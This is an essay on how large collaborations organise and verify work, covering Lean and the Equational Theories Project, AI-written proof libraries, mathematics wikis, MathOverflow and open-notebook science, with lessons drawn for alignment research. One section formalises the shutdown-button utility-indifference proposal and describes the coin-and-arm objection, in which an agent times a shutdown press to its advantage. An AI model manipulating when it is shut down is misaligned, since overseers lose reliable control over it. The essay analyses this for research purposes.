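The questions are about operations that combine two things to make a third, such as addition or subtraction. A magma is any set with one such operation, written here as ◇. A law is an equation that holds whatever you substitute for its letters. For example, the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, holds for addition but not subtraction.

One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. For example, if a magma obeys x = x ◇ y, then combining x with anything gives x, so the magma also obeys x = x ◇ (y ◇ x). The associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, does not imply the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. A counterexample is any magma with at least two members in which x ◇ y always equals x. Both sides of the associative law equal x, so that law holds, but the commutative law fails because x ◇ y is x and y ◇ x is y.

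There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. Each might imply any of the other 4,693, which makes 22,028,942 possible implications. No algorithm can settle every question of this kind, and some false implications have only infinite counterexamples.

Many of the questions were easy, however, and answers often followed from other answers, because if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. About 37 percent of the implications were true, and only 10,657 of those needed a proof of their own. Computers used brute force to refute 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false ones with a set of 524 magmas, each with at most four members. By 16 October, three weeks after the launch, only 362 implications were still unknown.

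Those took much longer. Perhaps two dozen of the false implications needed delicate constructions of their own, and the hardest took several people several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. The contributors finished the job on 14 April 2025.

Tao chose the problem to suit the experiment. He first suggested it on social media in 2023, when some people found it interesting but nobody volunteered. More than a year later, he was looking for a pilot project. Slides that Bolan and colleagues prepared for a September 2025 talk list his criteria. He wanted a problem that split into loosely connected pieces that needed little advanced mathematics and that both people and programs could work on. Solving one piece should help with others, contributions should be easy to check, progress should be measurable as a number, and there should be an appealing way to display the results. The slides describe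 the conditions as "maximally favorable", so the project's success is much stronger evidence about problems of this kind than about others.

### From a chat message to a merged proof

A contribution usually began on Zulip, a chat service where Lean's users already gathered. Somebody would describe a proof, or a program that might settle a batch of implications. If this led to further work, an organiser posted a task on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. A contributor claimed the task by commenting on it, and a script ensured that only one person could claim each task at a time. Anyone who got stuck could give the task back.

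Contributors could write easy proofs directly in Lean. For harder ones, somebody first wrote the argument up in the blueprint, a human-readable document that breaks a proof into small lemmas and links each one to its Lean code. The person who found a proof did not have to formalise it.

The contributor then submitted the finished code as a pull request, a proposal to change the shared repository. Scripts compiled the code and ran two further programs to recheck the proofs. Organisers reviewed it and merged it into the main copy if everything was in order.

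Tao had spent a lot of time keeping the list of claims by hand in an earlier project, which formalised a proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Automating the list freed the organisers to help contributors and review their work. The people formalising Fermat's Last Theorem have since adopted the same system.

Contributors to the Equational Theories Project wrote its blueprint as they went, because nobody had the proofs yet. In most Lean projects a proof already exists on paper, so the organisers can write the whole blueprint first and hand out the pieces. The Equational Theories blueprint ended up as the only comprehensive record of the techniques contributors used.

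The Equational Theories Project (2024) also accepted claims that had not been fully checked. Its repository separated "proven" implications, which Lean had verified, from "conjectured" ones, which included all other claims by people or programs. A dashboard counted both. Contributors could therefore share and use unfinished results without mistaking them for settled ones. A web page also let anyone enter the multiplication table of a finite magma and see which laws it obeyed. If the table refuted an open implication, the page explained how to submit it.

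### Working with strangers

A Polymath moderator has to read the comments and fit them together. Bolan and colleagues say this approach clearly could not scale to more than twenty million statements, and that ordinary collaboration would have failed too. A typical mathematical team has fewer than ten members, who may know one another, share much of their training, and check one another's drafts. The Equational Theories Project had contributors in many time zones, some without graduate training in mathematics, and they produced far more material than any one of them could read.

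In Tao's thread *Writing the paper* (2025), Alex Meiburg, one of the authors, said that verification in Lean had let contributors divide the work without having to "trust" each other, and suggested that this might interest people more than the algebra did. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, makes a similar point in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), saying that mathematicians love Lean most for letting them work with people they have never met.

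The checks were needed because, according to Bolan and colleagues, many of the informal proofs contained non-trivial errors. Petracci, a co-author, wrote a master's thesis on one of the false implications and found mistakes in the informal proof while formalising it in Lean.

People still had plenty of work to do. Maintainers welcomed newcomers, wrote tasks, repaired the scripts, reviewed the code, settled the basic definitions and helped anyone who was stuck in a proof. Bolan and colleagues compare the role to running a large laboratory, since it takes both research skill and a willingness to spend most of one's time organising other people. They regret starting with too few maintainers. Contributors developed a theory of free magmas, for instance, before noticing that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already had one, and by then it did not seem worth rewriting the code. A proof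 assistant will accept a correct proof of something that is already in the library, so it does not prevent the kind of reinvention that happened with utility indifference.

### What Lean could not check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. If someone wrote the statement incorrectly, the proof is still valid but the result is useless. Bolan and colleagues say that only human review can catch such a mistake. The risk was small in this project because nearly all the statements had the same form and the definition of a magma fits on one line.

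Programs outside Lean were another weak point. Compiling 22 million theorems would have taken too long, so contributors formalised about 600,000 results and used ordinary scripts to derive the rest. The day after the project reached its goal, Mario Carneiro reported in Tao's thread that one of these scripts had "proved false". It had listed a certain law as both implying and not implying x = y, and a person noticed the error only because the output was absurd. Both underlying Lean theorems were correct, but one was about finite magmas and the other about infinite ones, and the script had apparently mixed them up.

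Automation may also have caused the project to miss some insights. Early on, contributors began using automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by following fixed rules. Bolan and colleagues suspect that these programs settled some implications that had more interesting, readable proofs. They cite one law for which contributors worked out a sophisticated theory before finite counterexamples made it unnecessary. If the counterexamples had come first, nobody would have found the theory.

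One question about finite magmas defeated everybody. It asks whether a finite magma that obeys

x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y))

must also obey

x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x.

For infinite magmas the answer is no. Bolan and colleagues count the finite question as two open implications, because every law has a mirror image with the order of the operation reversed. Tao (2024) opened a discussion of the finite question in *FINITE* in December 2024 by saying how remarkably little the group knew about the first law. Bolan and colleagues conjecture that the implication is false, but most of their methods for building counterexamples do not work on it. In June 2026, *Equation 677*, a chapter of the Equational Theories Project's blueprint, still presented the implication as a question.

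Writing the paper was slow as well. When Tao called for progress reports in April 2025, contributors had claimed but not finished four of the outstanding pieces, and nobody had claimed the section on finite magmas. One author had done 80 percent of a section the year before. Another had not started because of commitments to his students. The paper is dated December 2025, eight months after the last proof, whereas Polymath1 needed about six months for its write-up. Machine checking had removed one cause of delay, but someone still had to explain the group's work to readers.

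### Thirty-four authors and their roles

The project did not use Polymath's collective pseudonym. Its paper has 34 named authors, seven of whom list no affiliation. One of the 34, Pace Nielsen, had also taken part in Polymath8. Contributors registered as authors by submitting a pull request that listed what they had done. A companion document describes each author's part using CRediT, a standard set of contributor roles that includes software, validation and writing.

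This gives a hiring committee specific details that anyone can check in the repository's history, but it doesn't establish how much a role is worth. Shreyas Srinivas, a doctoral student who drafted the section on managing the project, pointed out in Tao's thread that publishing in an established journal would help most junior academics more than publishing in the new one Tao had suggested.

Mathematicians have since had to decide whether an AI system can be an author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a paper that lists "OpenAI" as the only author of its work on a Paul Erdős problem. When the employees who had prompted the model and checked the proof were named on the blog, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company deserved the credit. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which does not accept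 AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility.

The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI in mathematics that the International Mathematical Union endorses, also reserves authorship for people. Some mathematicians refused to sign it because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof can deserve authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the declaration's position as a political one that doesn't follow from the concept of an author alone.

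The Equational Theories Project makes the argument from responsibility look more complicated. None of its 34 authors could have vouched personally for every proof, and they did not need to, because a program checked the proofs. They were answerable for the definitions, the scripts and their account of the results. Someone who writes a conceptual argument has no such program to rely on and has to answer for all of it.

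Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, would rather change what people get credit for. They expect the profession's "ownership culture", built on priority and publication lists, to decline now that an AI system can produce a decent result within an hour. They argue that universities should judge people more by talks, discussion, mentoring and collaborative work. That would help anyone whose main contribution was asking good questions in a thread or keeping a project's tasks in order.

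### Language models, then and now

Language models were of little use for proofs, although many people in 2024 had hoped they would supply much of the work. In his slides, Tao called modern AI "the dog that did not bark". Automated theorem provers did far more. Contributors used language models to write code for the project's web pages and to complete lines of Lean. ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules for a law, and after contributors verified the rules, they could settle every implication from that law. For most of the difficult cases, the models produced no ideas that the participants had not already thought of.

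If the Equational Theories Project started today, AI systems would probably do most of what its volunteers did. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that uses thousands of language-model agents to translate textbooks into Lean. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The announcement was four pages long, and the Lean proof was 17 million lines.

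Nobody is going to read 17 million lines, which is the kind of outcome 25 Fields medallists had objected to in September. Tao (2026) published their declaration, which James Maynard also signed, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. When people solved a famous problem, the solution almost always contained new ideas, and other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying them until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies often announce solutions in a rush, without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. The medallists fear that ideas from AI will never enter mathematics properly unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

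Over 7,000 people had signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may take many people, which need not be a defect.

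Both sides expect people to interpret the proofs, but they disagree about how much harm comes from letting proofs accumulate first, a problem Olah and Carter called research debt. The accumulated mathematical results are at least true, whereas an equally large collection of AI-written alignment arguments would contain an unknown number of wrong ones.

### Tau Ceti

Tau Ceti is an attempt to put AI-written proofs into one usable library. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, is incubating it with the Mathlib Initiative. People write roadmaps for subjects such as partial differential equations, setting out which mathematics to formalise and how. AI agents write all the Lean code, which must pass a review by other AI agents, based on rubrics written by people, before it enters the library.

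The Lean FRO's Tau Ceti project keeps the older project's system for claiming tasks. According to *Tau Ceti*, contributors register an "intention" to work on part of a roadmap, and their agents receive instructions to leave other people's parts alone. The organisers are also willing to delete a formalisation if it would spoil a student's project.

The review rubrics focus on errors that Lean cannot detect. AI reviewers are instructed to look for statements that fail to capture the intended mathematics, and for vacuous ones. A theorem about every even prime larger than 2 is vacuous, because no such primes exist and any claim about them is true. The organisers do not assume that this review will be enough. They expect people to trust a definition only after others have proved more theorems with it and connected it to the rest of mathematics. They are also building ways for human and AI judges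 to compare reviews, to measure whether a rubric works.

Tau Ceti's organisers leave curating and clarifying mathematics to libraries such as Mathlib, saying that these are human activities. They also acknowledge a problem with access that they are not sure how to address. Volunteers on the Equational Theories Project needed a computer and some spare time, but contributors to Tau Ceti pay for the AI that writes their code.

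### Putting an alignment claim into Lean

The 2015 utility-indifference proposal is a good test of how widely machine checking could apply, because it has a formula. One claim to check is that an agent using the formula gains nothing by changing the chance that someone presses its shutdown button.

Fix the agent's first action, and let p be the chance that it leads to a press. Without a press the agent scores N. After a press it scores S plus the correction, E[N | no press] − E[S | press]. Its expected score is therefore

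(1 − p) · E[N | no press] + p · (E[S | press] + E[N | no press] − E[S | press]) = E[N | no press].

The S terms cancel and p drops out. Lean could check this once somebody had defined the outcomes, their probabilities and the two scores.

Even here, a reviewer would have to check that the formalisation includes the condition that p is less than 1. If the action makes a press certain, there are no outcomes without a press to average over, so E[N | no press] is undefined on paper. But Lean defines division by zero as zero, so it would accept a careless formalisation in which the agent gives every certain shutdown a score of exactly 0.

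The coin-and-arm objection can also be formalized in Lean. Lean would accept both the objection and the theorem, because they do not conflict. The chance of a press no longer appears in the formula, but the agent can still gain by arranging for the press to happen when its luck is bad. A library containing only the theorem, under the title "the agent is indifferent to its shutdown button", would mislead most of its readers even though its proofs had no errors.

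| Part of the claim | Could Lean check it? | What people would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a press drops out of the score | Yes | Whether the definitions make sense in extreme cases |
| The agent builds the arm in the coin example | Yes | Whether real agents would face anything similar |
| The agent has no incentive to manipulate the button | Only after someone defines "incentive to manipulate" | Which definition captures the worry |
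| A trained AI system would behave as the formula predicts | No | Whether experiments on weaker systems are good evidence |
| An agent that accepts shutdown is what designers should want | No | What the shutdown problem is |

Most of the disagreement in the literature falls in the last three rows. A machine-checked version of Thornley's theorem would help a newcomer see exactly which condition Thorstad disputes, but it would not bring Thornley and Thorstad closer to agreement.

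Human review would also take more work. Contributors to the Equational Theories Project agreed on one definition of a magma and used it to state 22 million questions. Papers on shutdown use so many different models of the problem that reviewers would have to examine a new set of definitions for almost every paper. In his slides, Tao expects difficulty even within mathematics, where less elementary subjects are harder to put into Lean, and suggests that contributors may need to start with a lighter tool that does not verify everything.

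Alignment researchers could use some of the project's methods without Lean. They could post and claim tasks, keep a blueprint that links each argument to its assumptions and known objections, and label claims as proven or conjectured. In the Equational Theories Project, a contributor could move a claim from "conjectured" to "proven" by submitting code that compiled. For most alignment claims, a maintainer would have to decide whether to change the label and persuade anyone who disagreed.

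## Mathematics wikis: the nLab, the Stacks project and the Tricki

A wiki is a website whose readers can edit its pages. It should suit consolidation better than a comment thread because contributors keep rewriting one text, so a newcomer can read the current version without following the conversation that produced it. However, people still have to do the rewriting and decide whose version stays.

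The Polymath wiki held background material for the threads, whereas the main purpose of the nLab, the Stacks project and the Tricki was to produce a shared text. The nLab and the Stacks project have become references that mathematicians use regularly. The Tricki is now a static copy of the original site.

### The nLab: a lab book that anyone can write in

The nLab covers mathematics, physics and philosophy from the viewpoint of category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps between them. Urs Schreiber set it up in November 2008 with software provided by Jacques Distler. Schreiber belonged to a group who discussed the subject on a blog, the n-Category Café, and wanted somewhere to develop and index the ideas that came up there.

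Contributors compare the nLab to a lab book shared by several researchers. They use it for seminar notes, summaries of known work and ideas for future research. They call their reasons for running it "ultimately selfish", since its purpose is to make their own research easier. They keep it public so that strangers can use work in progress and perhaps add something helpful in return.

Anyone can edit a page on the nLab. Newcomers are expected to be willing to engage with the existing contributors and material from the category-theoretic point of view. Contributors will ask someone to leave if their work has little to do with everyone else's and gets in the way. Pages can be unfinished, and many are stubs. The site's description says that visitors who are annoyed by a bad page should improve it.

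Editors explain their changes on a separate discussion board, the nForum, which soon drew conversation away from the blog. In *Grinding to a Halt?* (2010), a discussion at the Café, David Corfield observed that once people began giving reasons for their edits, the nForum filled with the sort of debate the blog used to host, and he wondered whether something had been lost. Another contributor thought the gains were much larger than any loss, because the nLab was a serious research tool in a way the blog could never be.

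The nLab entry on the history of mathematics had a typical start. On 6 August 2011, zskoda (2011) announced the page on the nForum. Schreiber replied the same day, after linking the entry to the site's table of contents for mathematics and rewording a sentence about what nLab contributors are mostly interested in. He quoted the original sentence, so zskoda could see what had changed and object.

In the 43rd revision of the nLab's page about itself, an anonymous editor added string theory as an accepted viewpoint for articles on physics and wrote it into the rule about who may join. Another contributor later used the page's history to trace every mention of string theory to that revision, and undid it. The history made the repair easy once someone had noticed the problem, but until then a visitor would have read one stranger's opinion as the policy of the whole group.

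Open editing did not spread the work very widely. According to a 2013 draft description of the site on the nForum, many people had contributed to the nLab, but it was predominantly the product of one person's research. One contributor said they had become less active because the group's early growth, which was slow but steady and exciting, had levelled off at the same few people, and others dropped in to ask a question but never stayed.

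Mixing research notes with reference material creates another difficulty. The nLab's stated aim is to indicate which parts of an entry are traditional, which are modern but widely accepted reformulations, and which are a contributor's original research. One contributor wrote on the nForum that in practice the original research fits in so neatly that readers who don't know the topic can hardly tell it apart, and that ideally this is how it should be. Such blending is fairly harmless when the original part is a theorem with a proof. But on a page about AI deception, a reader who could not tell one researcher's proposal from the accepted view would get a wrong idea of the field.

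### The Stacks project: one maintainer and permanent tags

Johan de Jong of Columbia University maintains the Stacks project, an open online textbook on algebraic geometry. It is named after algebraic stacks, which are, roughly, geometric spaces with added information about symmetries. By July 2022 it had 115 chapters and about 7,500 pages. The text was still changing, so page numbers were not a safe way to cite it.

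Readers can comment on any result or send in a correction, but de Jong reviews each change before it enters the text. Authors who use the book cite "The Stacks project authors", and the project keeps a list of contributors' names. Polymath also combines a collective name with individual acknowledgements, and it has the same weakness, since the citation does not identify who wrote a particular lemma.

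Citing a text that keeps changing is difficult. If a paper cites Lemma 5.3 and de Jong inserts a new lemma before it, Lemma 5.3 becomes Lemma 5.4 and the paper points to the wrong result. Each result also has a label in the source files, but that can change too. The Stacks Project's *The tags system* gives the example of a lemma labelled "lemma-stalk-exact", which de Jong might later want to rename "lemma-stalk-functor-exact". He wanted the labels to stay readable and editable, so they could not be permanent.

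Cathy O'Neil thought of the solution, and de Jong implemented it:

1. Each result or definition gets a tag, a string of four capital letters and digits such as 0123. The tag has no meaning, so nobody will ever have a reason to improve it.
2. The project keeps a record of which result each tag belongs to. If de Jong renames the lemma or moves it to another chapter, the record changes and the tag does not.
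3. An author who wants to cite the lemma finds its tag by clicking on the lemma's name in the PDF, and prints the tag in the paper.
4. A reader types the tag into a search box on the project's website, or follows a link from the paper, and arrives at the lemma wherever it now is.

The system works only if authors use it. The Stacks Project reminded readers that they could cite the current numbering, but should use tags if they wanted their references to work in the long term. Lemmas the book no longer needs move to a chapter called "Obsolete", so old citations still lead to them.

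Other projects have adopted the idea. *Tags explained* describes how Kerodon, another online textbook, extends it to remarks, exercises and single equations. *The Tag System* sets out the same rules for The Clowder Project in almost the same words. Lean's Mathlib lets users attach a Stacks or Kerodon tag to a formal result, with an optional comment, so that someone reading the code can find the same lemma explained in prose. The writers of the two versions do not need to coordinate, because each can reorganise their own text without breaking the link.

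De Jong has to review a great deal to keep control of the Stacks project, and the book depends on his continuing to do it. The nLab doesn't, in principle, need one person to review every change, but it also came to rely heavily on one person. The practical difference between the two may lie more in when errors get caught than in how many people do most of the work. Someone checks each change to the Stacks project before readers see it, whereas changes to the nLab appear before anyone else has checked them.

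### The Tricki: advice with nobody asking

Timothy Gowers wanted a wiki about how to solve problems, organised by technique. *Feeling Tricki?* (Carr, 2009) traces the idea to a post on Gowers's blog in September 2007. According to *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (Rehmeyer, 2010), a reader of the blog then offered the technical help that made the wiki possible. The Tricki, short for "tricks wiki", opened in spring 2009, a few months after Polymath1 began.

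Some of its advice was very general, such as inventing an easier problem that sheds light on the one you can't solve. Other advice was specific. One suggestion was to turn a linear differential equation into a polynomial one by taking its Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a combination of waves. Take the equation

y″ − y = f,

where f is known and y is not. After the transform, differentiating y amounts to multiplying by iω, where ω is the frequency of a wave. Writing Y and F for the transforms of y and f, the equation becomes

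(−ω² − 1)Y = F.

Dividing gives Y = −F/(ω² + 1), and transforming back gives a solution y. A textbook might include this method as a step in one proof, while a Tricki article was supposed to explain when to think of using it.

*Developing a 21st Century Global Library for Mathematics Research* (2014) still described the Tricki as "intended to develop" into a large store of techniques. The site is now a static copy from August 2020. According to its front page, nobody is actively maintaining it, but "excellent articles" remain. The page also recommends MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site.

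It may have declined partly because writing for a wiki does little for a career. Joho the Blog's *Michael Nielsen on the networking of science* reports a talk in which Nielsen discussed Qwiki, a super-textbook of quantum mechanics that a graduate student proposed in 2005. The site was well built and well marketed, but like many other science wikis, it failed to attract regular contributors. Nielsen said this was because one mediocre paper does more for a young scientist than a series of brilliant wiki contributions. An essay that the P2P Foundation reposted as *Why is networked science stalled?* makes the same argument about wikis on string theory and genetics.

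This cannot be the whole explanation. MathOverflow answers are not papers either, yet the site opened in September 2009, the same year as the Tricki, and had 22,531 questions two years later. The nLab's contributors had no more to gain professionally than the Tricki's, and they kept contributing.

There may also be too few people who both know a technique well and want to write about it for a wiki. Projects like this can depend on a famous founder. On Terence Tao's wiki about dispersive equations, which describe how waves spread out, Tao made the only content edit in one thirty-day period.

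The best explanation may be that writing a Tricki article did not help the person who wrote it. A mathematician who could explain the Fourier trick already knew it, and had no particular reader in mind. Contributors to the nLab, by contrast, write up definitions they need for their own research, and on MathOverflow someone is waiting for the answer. This is an inference from comparing the sites, and it does not rule out simpler causes such as awkward software.

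Gowers is now building another public collection about how people find proofs, and this time contributors will have much less freedom. He argues against inviting free-form accounts, partly because people forget where an idea came from within seconds, and what seems obvious to one person may not to another. The collection would also become disorganised without careful moderation. Contributors will therefore enter each proof through an interface that does not let them type. They can select expressions already on the screen, click buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject obvious suggestions.

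For example, a contributor looking for an object x with some property cannot simply produce a clever x. They can put in a placeholder and collect the conditions it would have to meet until a suitable object emerges. This restriction forces them to show where the idea came from. Gowers also has money to pay moderators to check whether each entry is worth keeping, and he hopes to have about 1,000 entries by autumn 2027.

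In a March talk, Gowers (2026) described the prototype as working but very preliminary. The project's main purpose is to train AI systems. In 2025 Gowers expected these systems to struggle with research-level problems, but they have since solved several famous ones without the project. The collection could still help people learn where the ideas in a difficult proof come from, as the Tricki was meant to.

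### MathOverflow: answering a particular person

MathOverflow's founders kept its purpose narrow. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Global Math Commons*, a question should be specific, answerable and at research level, but not so hard that it amounts to a research programme. The site is not an encyclopedia or a place for long arguments about controversial topics. Users vote on answers. Those who write good answers earn reputation points, which gradually give them more power to edit the site.

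Tausczik and Pennebaker's *Participation in an Online Mathematics Community* combined a survey with records of what people posted, and concluded that building a reputation is an important incentive to participate. Tausczik's *Citation and Attribution in Open Science* found that some mathematicians cite MathOverflow as a legitimate source in published work, although some of the references and attributions had problems.

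*Collaborative Problem Solving* (Tausczik, Kittur and Kraut, 2014) is the most detailed study of how people work together on the site. It used a random sample of 150 research questions, leaving out career advice, requests for references and anything other users had rejected as too easy. The questions had attracted 737 comments, answers and edits. Four people with undergraduate-level mathematics sorted these contributions into five kinds of "collaborative act", with at least three people coding each one. They also rated how much each one contributed on a scale from 0 to 4, which the researchers rescaled to 0 to 1. Tausczik also interviewed 16 of the site's most active users.

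One of the sampled questions was "Is the theory of categories decidable?" Roughly, the question is whether some algorithm could sort true statements about categories from false ones. The first respondents said it was too vague to answer. Joel David Hamkins offered two interpretations and answered both. François Dorais then wrote a precise logical version, and the asker rewrote the question to match. Hamkins and Dorais argued about how to solve it, then posted equivalent solutions at the same time. These covered the general case but not a special case the asker had mentioned. A day later Bjorn Poonen, an expert in the relevant area, built on both answers to settle the special case.

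Tausczik and colleagues followed each question hour by hour for its first two days to find out which acts helped. They measured quality by the best answer's vote score and estimated how much each act changed that score, controlling for the previous hour's score, the question's age, and fixed differences between questions.

| Collaborative act | Share of questions with at least one | Estimated change in the best answer's score |
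|---|---|---|
| Providing information | 91% | +0.35 in the same hour |
| Clarifying the question | 38% | −0.08 in the same hour, −0.08 in the next, +0.16 in the third |
| Critiquing an answer | 45% | No clear change for two hours, then +0.08 |
| Revising an answer | 43% | +0.51 in the same hour |
| Extending an answer | 22% | +0.43 in the same hour |

These effects look large next to the score's average hourly rise of 0.06 points, partly because each estimate is for a contribution with the highest possible rating. The average revision was rated 0.28, which would make it worth about 0.14 points. The average piece of new information would be worth about 0.15. This agrees with the study's main conclusion that improving someone else's answer is about as valuable as adding something new.

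The evidence that clarification helps is weaker than Tausczik and colleagues suggest, because its two early losses add up to 0.16 points, which roughly cancels the later gain. They conclude that every kind of act improved the solution, but that clarifying and critiquing took longer to do so. Their explanation for the losses is plausible. A clearer question can reveal that the existing answers don't address it, which lowers their scores until someone writes a better one.

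The five acts together explained only 3.3 percent of the variation in how scores changed. Votes are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a revision might draw readers back to a question, and some of them would vote for the answer whether or not the revision had improved it. The interviews are better evidence that criticism helps. One professor said that other people's comments had turned his first answer from a B-minus paper into an A-minus one.

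Attaching names to answers also makes users hesitate to edit them directly, because they feel that an answer belongs to its author. They put definitions and partial ideas in the comments instead, and answers that build on earlier ones aren't linked to them. Tausczik and colleagues suggest shared ownership of answers and a section for partial work. They also propose rewarding a critique with as many points as the improvement it inspires, but from a separate pool. Conceptual alignment research could reward critiques in a similar way, since a person who finds the flaw in a proposal may contribute as much as its author.

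### What a tag could do for a disputed concept

The category theory question shows how much work it can take to decide what a question means. The discussion ended well partly because one person had asked the question and could accept Dorais's version. No one person has that authority over the AI shutdown problem. Soares and colleagues, Thornley and Thorstad each define it differently, and none of them can settle which definition to use by editing the question.

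Permanent tags could at least stop people from talking past one another. Each of the three definitions and each condition of Thornley's theorem would have its own tag. Thorstad could then cite the exact condition he disputes. When Thornley posted a fourth version of his proposal, readers could check whether the objection still applied.

The Stacks rule would need one change, because an alignment tag would have to point to fixed wording. A revised definition would get a new tag and a link back to the old one. De Jong can reword a lemma or give it a shorter proof without changing its tag, because it is still the same lemma. But a small change to the wording of a disputed concept may produce a different concept. In the dispute over the coin-collecting agents, two definitions of "usefulness" led to opposite verdicts on the same behaviour.

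Tags alone would leave a newcomer with a set of definitions, so someone would also have to maintain a page explaining how they differ. For each definition, the page could list who uses it, which results depend on it and which objections apply to it. It would also help to separate standard material from original research, as the nLab aims to do. Such a page might have saved the reader who reinvented utility indifference some trouble, provided it also described the known patch for the bad-news problem.

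The harder decision is which definition goes at the top. The nLab's editors could undo the string theory revision without much argument because the site has a declared point of view, but alignment researchers do not share one. A single maintainer could choose the definition, but would be in a weaker position than de Jong, who can reject a faulty lemma by pointing to the error. Rejecting Thorstad's assumption would mean taking a side, and researchers who disagreed might stop using the page. The maintainer could instead state each position in terms its supporters accept, without ruling on who is right. Readers would probably trust such a page more, but they would learn less from it about which ideas to give up.

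Such a wiki would also need willing writers. In *Should we use wiki to improve knowledge management*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose community has close ties to alignment research, one user explained why they did not feel like editing a wiki for that community. They expected no comments, did not know who would read the page or when, and doubted that readers would notice who had written it. The forum itself had none of these problems. Signed entries under each tag would solve the last problem, and a page that began as an answer to someone's question would have at least one reader. Even so, Arbital, a wiki built for explaining alignment, later ran short of writers.

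## Open-notebook science: publishing the daily record of research

Most laboratory scientists already keep a notebook, whereas writing for a wiki is extra work. In open-notebook science, they put the notebook online as they work, including the experiments that fail. Jean-Claude Bradley, a chemist at Drexel University in Philadelphia, coined the term in September 2006. As Harding (2019) recalls in *Open notebook science can maximize impact for rare disease projects*, Bradley wanted the rest of the world to have all the information that researchers used to reach their conclusions. He told Poynder (2010), in *Interview With Jean-Claude Bradley*, that there should be "no insider information".

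Bradley had once been a secretive scientist with several patents. In 2005 he left a collaborator who did not want to work openly, and he started UsefulChem, a project to make antimalarial compounds.

Open access lets anyone read a finished paper for free. Authors who also share their data let readers check the paper's results, but usually only after months or years, and experiments left out of the paper may never appear. Bradley published his laboratory's raw data within hours. He used a separate term, partial notebook science, for the work of people who withheld some experiments or released them late.

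### An experiment that failed in public

UsefulChem's *Exp 003* (2006) is a typical entry. It begins on 9 February with the experiment's aim, to join four ingredients in a single step (the Ugi reaction) and then close the resulting molecule into a ring. Nobody expected the product to work against malaria. The experiment was practice for a similar molecule that the group hoped to make once it had the right ingredient.

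The procedure lists the amount of each ingredient and the order in which to add them to 50 millilitres of methanol. A log records when the students took each sample, sometimes to the minute, and links to the raw measurements, which were inconclusive. One instrument, which identifies molecules by their mass, may have been badly calibrated. Another test suggested that the ingredients had joined up but the ring had not closed, perhaps because nobody had heated the mixture in the last step. In March a student added more acid and heated it, but the test plates showed nothing, and it was unclear how much product was left in the flask. The student suggested trying another solvent and wrote "Aborted". The task listed under "NEXT" was to find out whether the reaction had worked and, if not, what had happened.

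Meanwhile, a reader had commented that this kind of reaction works better in a concentrated solution and suggested using 5 millilitres of methanol. Bradley replied the next day that the group would check. He had also asked the students to add information that would make their work easier to understand.

UsefulChem's *Exp 006* (2006), dated 29 March, cites the comment as its reason for using a solution about six times as concentrated as the first. It also uses the solvent the student had suggested. In June, UsefulChem's *Exp 014* (2006) repeated experiment 006 at about eleven times the concentration. Readers of the three entries can see what changed between attempts and why the first change was made.

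The comment seems to have been good advice. In *Optimization of the Ugi Reaction Using Parallel Synthesis and Automated Liquid Handling*, Bradley, Baig Mirza and colleagues (2008) ran 48 versions of a Ugi reaction three times each. The best yield, 66 percent, came from a solution nearly 100 times as concentrated as the one in experiment 003, though it had different ingredients.

In January, UsefulChem (2008) reported that the first two compounds tested as drugs were about a hundredth as active as the standard substances used for comparison. But every step was public, from the computer predictions through the chemistry to the tests in another laboratory.

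Bradley also found a good way to correct the record. He ran a contest in which students measured how well chemicals dissolve in common solvents, and judges commented on their notebooks. Unreliable measurements stayed in the database, labeled "DONOTUSE". Ordinary searches left them out, but anyone could look them up and investigate what had gone wrong.

The biochemist Cameron Neylon recalls in *Through a PRISM darkly* that when he saw UsefulChem's revised pages, he first thought that you should never modify the notebook. His own system had originally prevented edits, until typing errors became too annoying. UsefulChem's wiki got round the objection by keeping every version of a page at its own address.

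### Praziquantel: help from outside chemists

Matthew Todd of the University of Sydney used open notebooks to improve praziquantel, the main drug for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Praziquantel is a mixture of two mirror-image forms of a molecule. One form kills the worms, while the other makes the pill taste extremely bitter and is associated with side effects. Todd wanted a way to make only the useful form without raising the price much. The existing drug cost about 10 US cents a gram, and patients would need only half as much of the pure form, so it could cost about 20 cents a gram.

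Todd began discussing the project on a website called The Synaptic Leap in January 2006 and got little help at first. Årdal and Røttingen (2012), in *Open Source Drug Discovery in Practice*, counted 35 new posts between 2006 and 2008, and other people wrote four of them. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Australian government then agreed to fund the project, and laboratory work began in January 2010 with a full-time postdoctoral researcher. Outsiders' share of new posts rose from 10 percent to 30 percent. Todd was also giving talks and seeking publicity at this time, so the money was probably not the only cause.

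*Resolution of Praziquantel* (Woelfle, Seerden and colleagues, 2011) describes how the team changed its approach to making the drug. The team first tried two ways of producing only the useful form, one suggested by an outsider, but neither worked. People on the website and elsewhere argued that it would be cheaper to make both forms and separate them. The usual method is to add an acid that is itself a single mirror-image form, so that one form of the drug crystallises more readily than the other. The team made this its priority.

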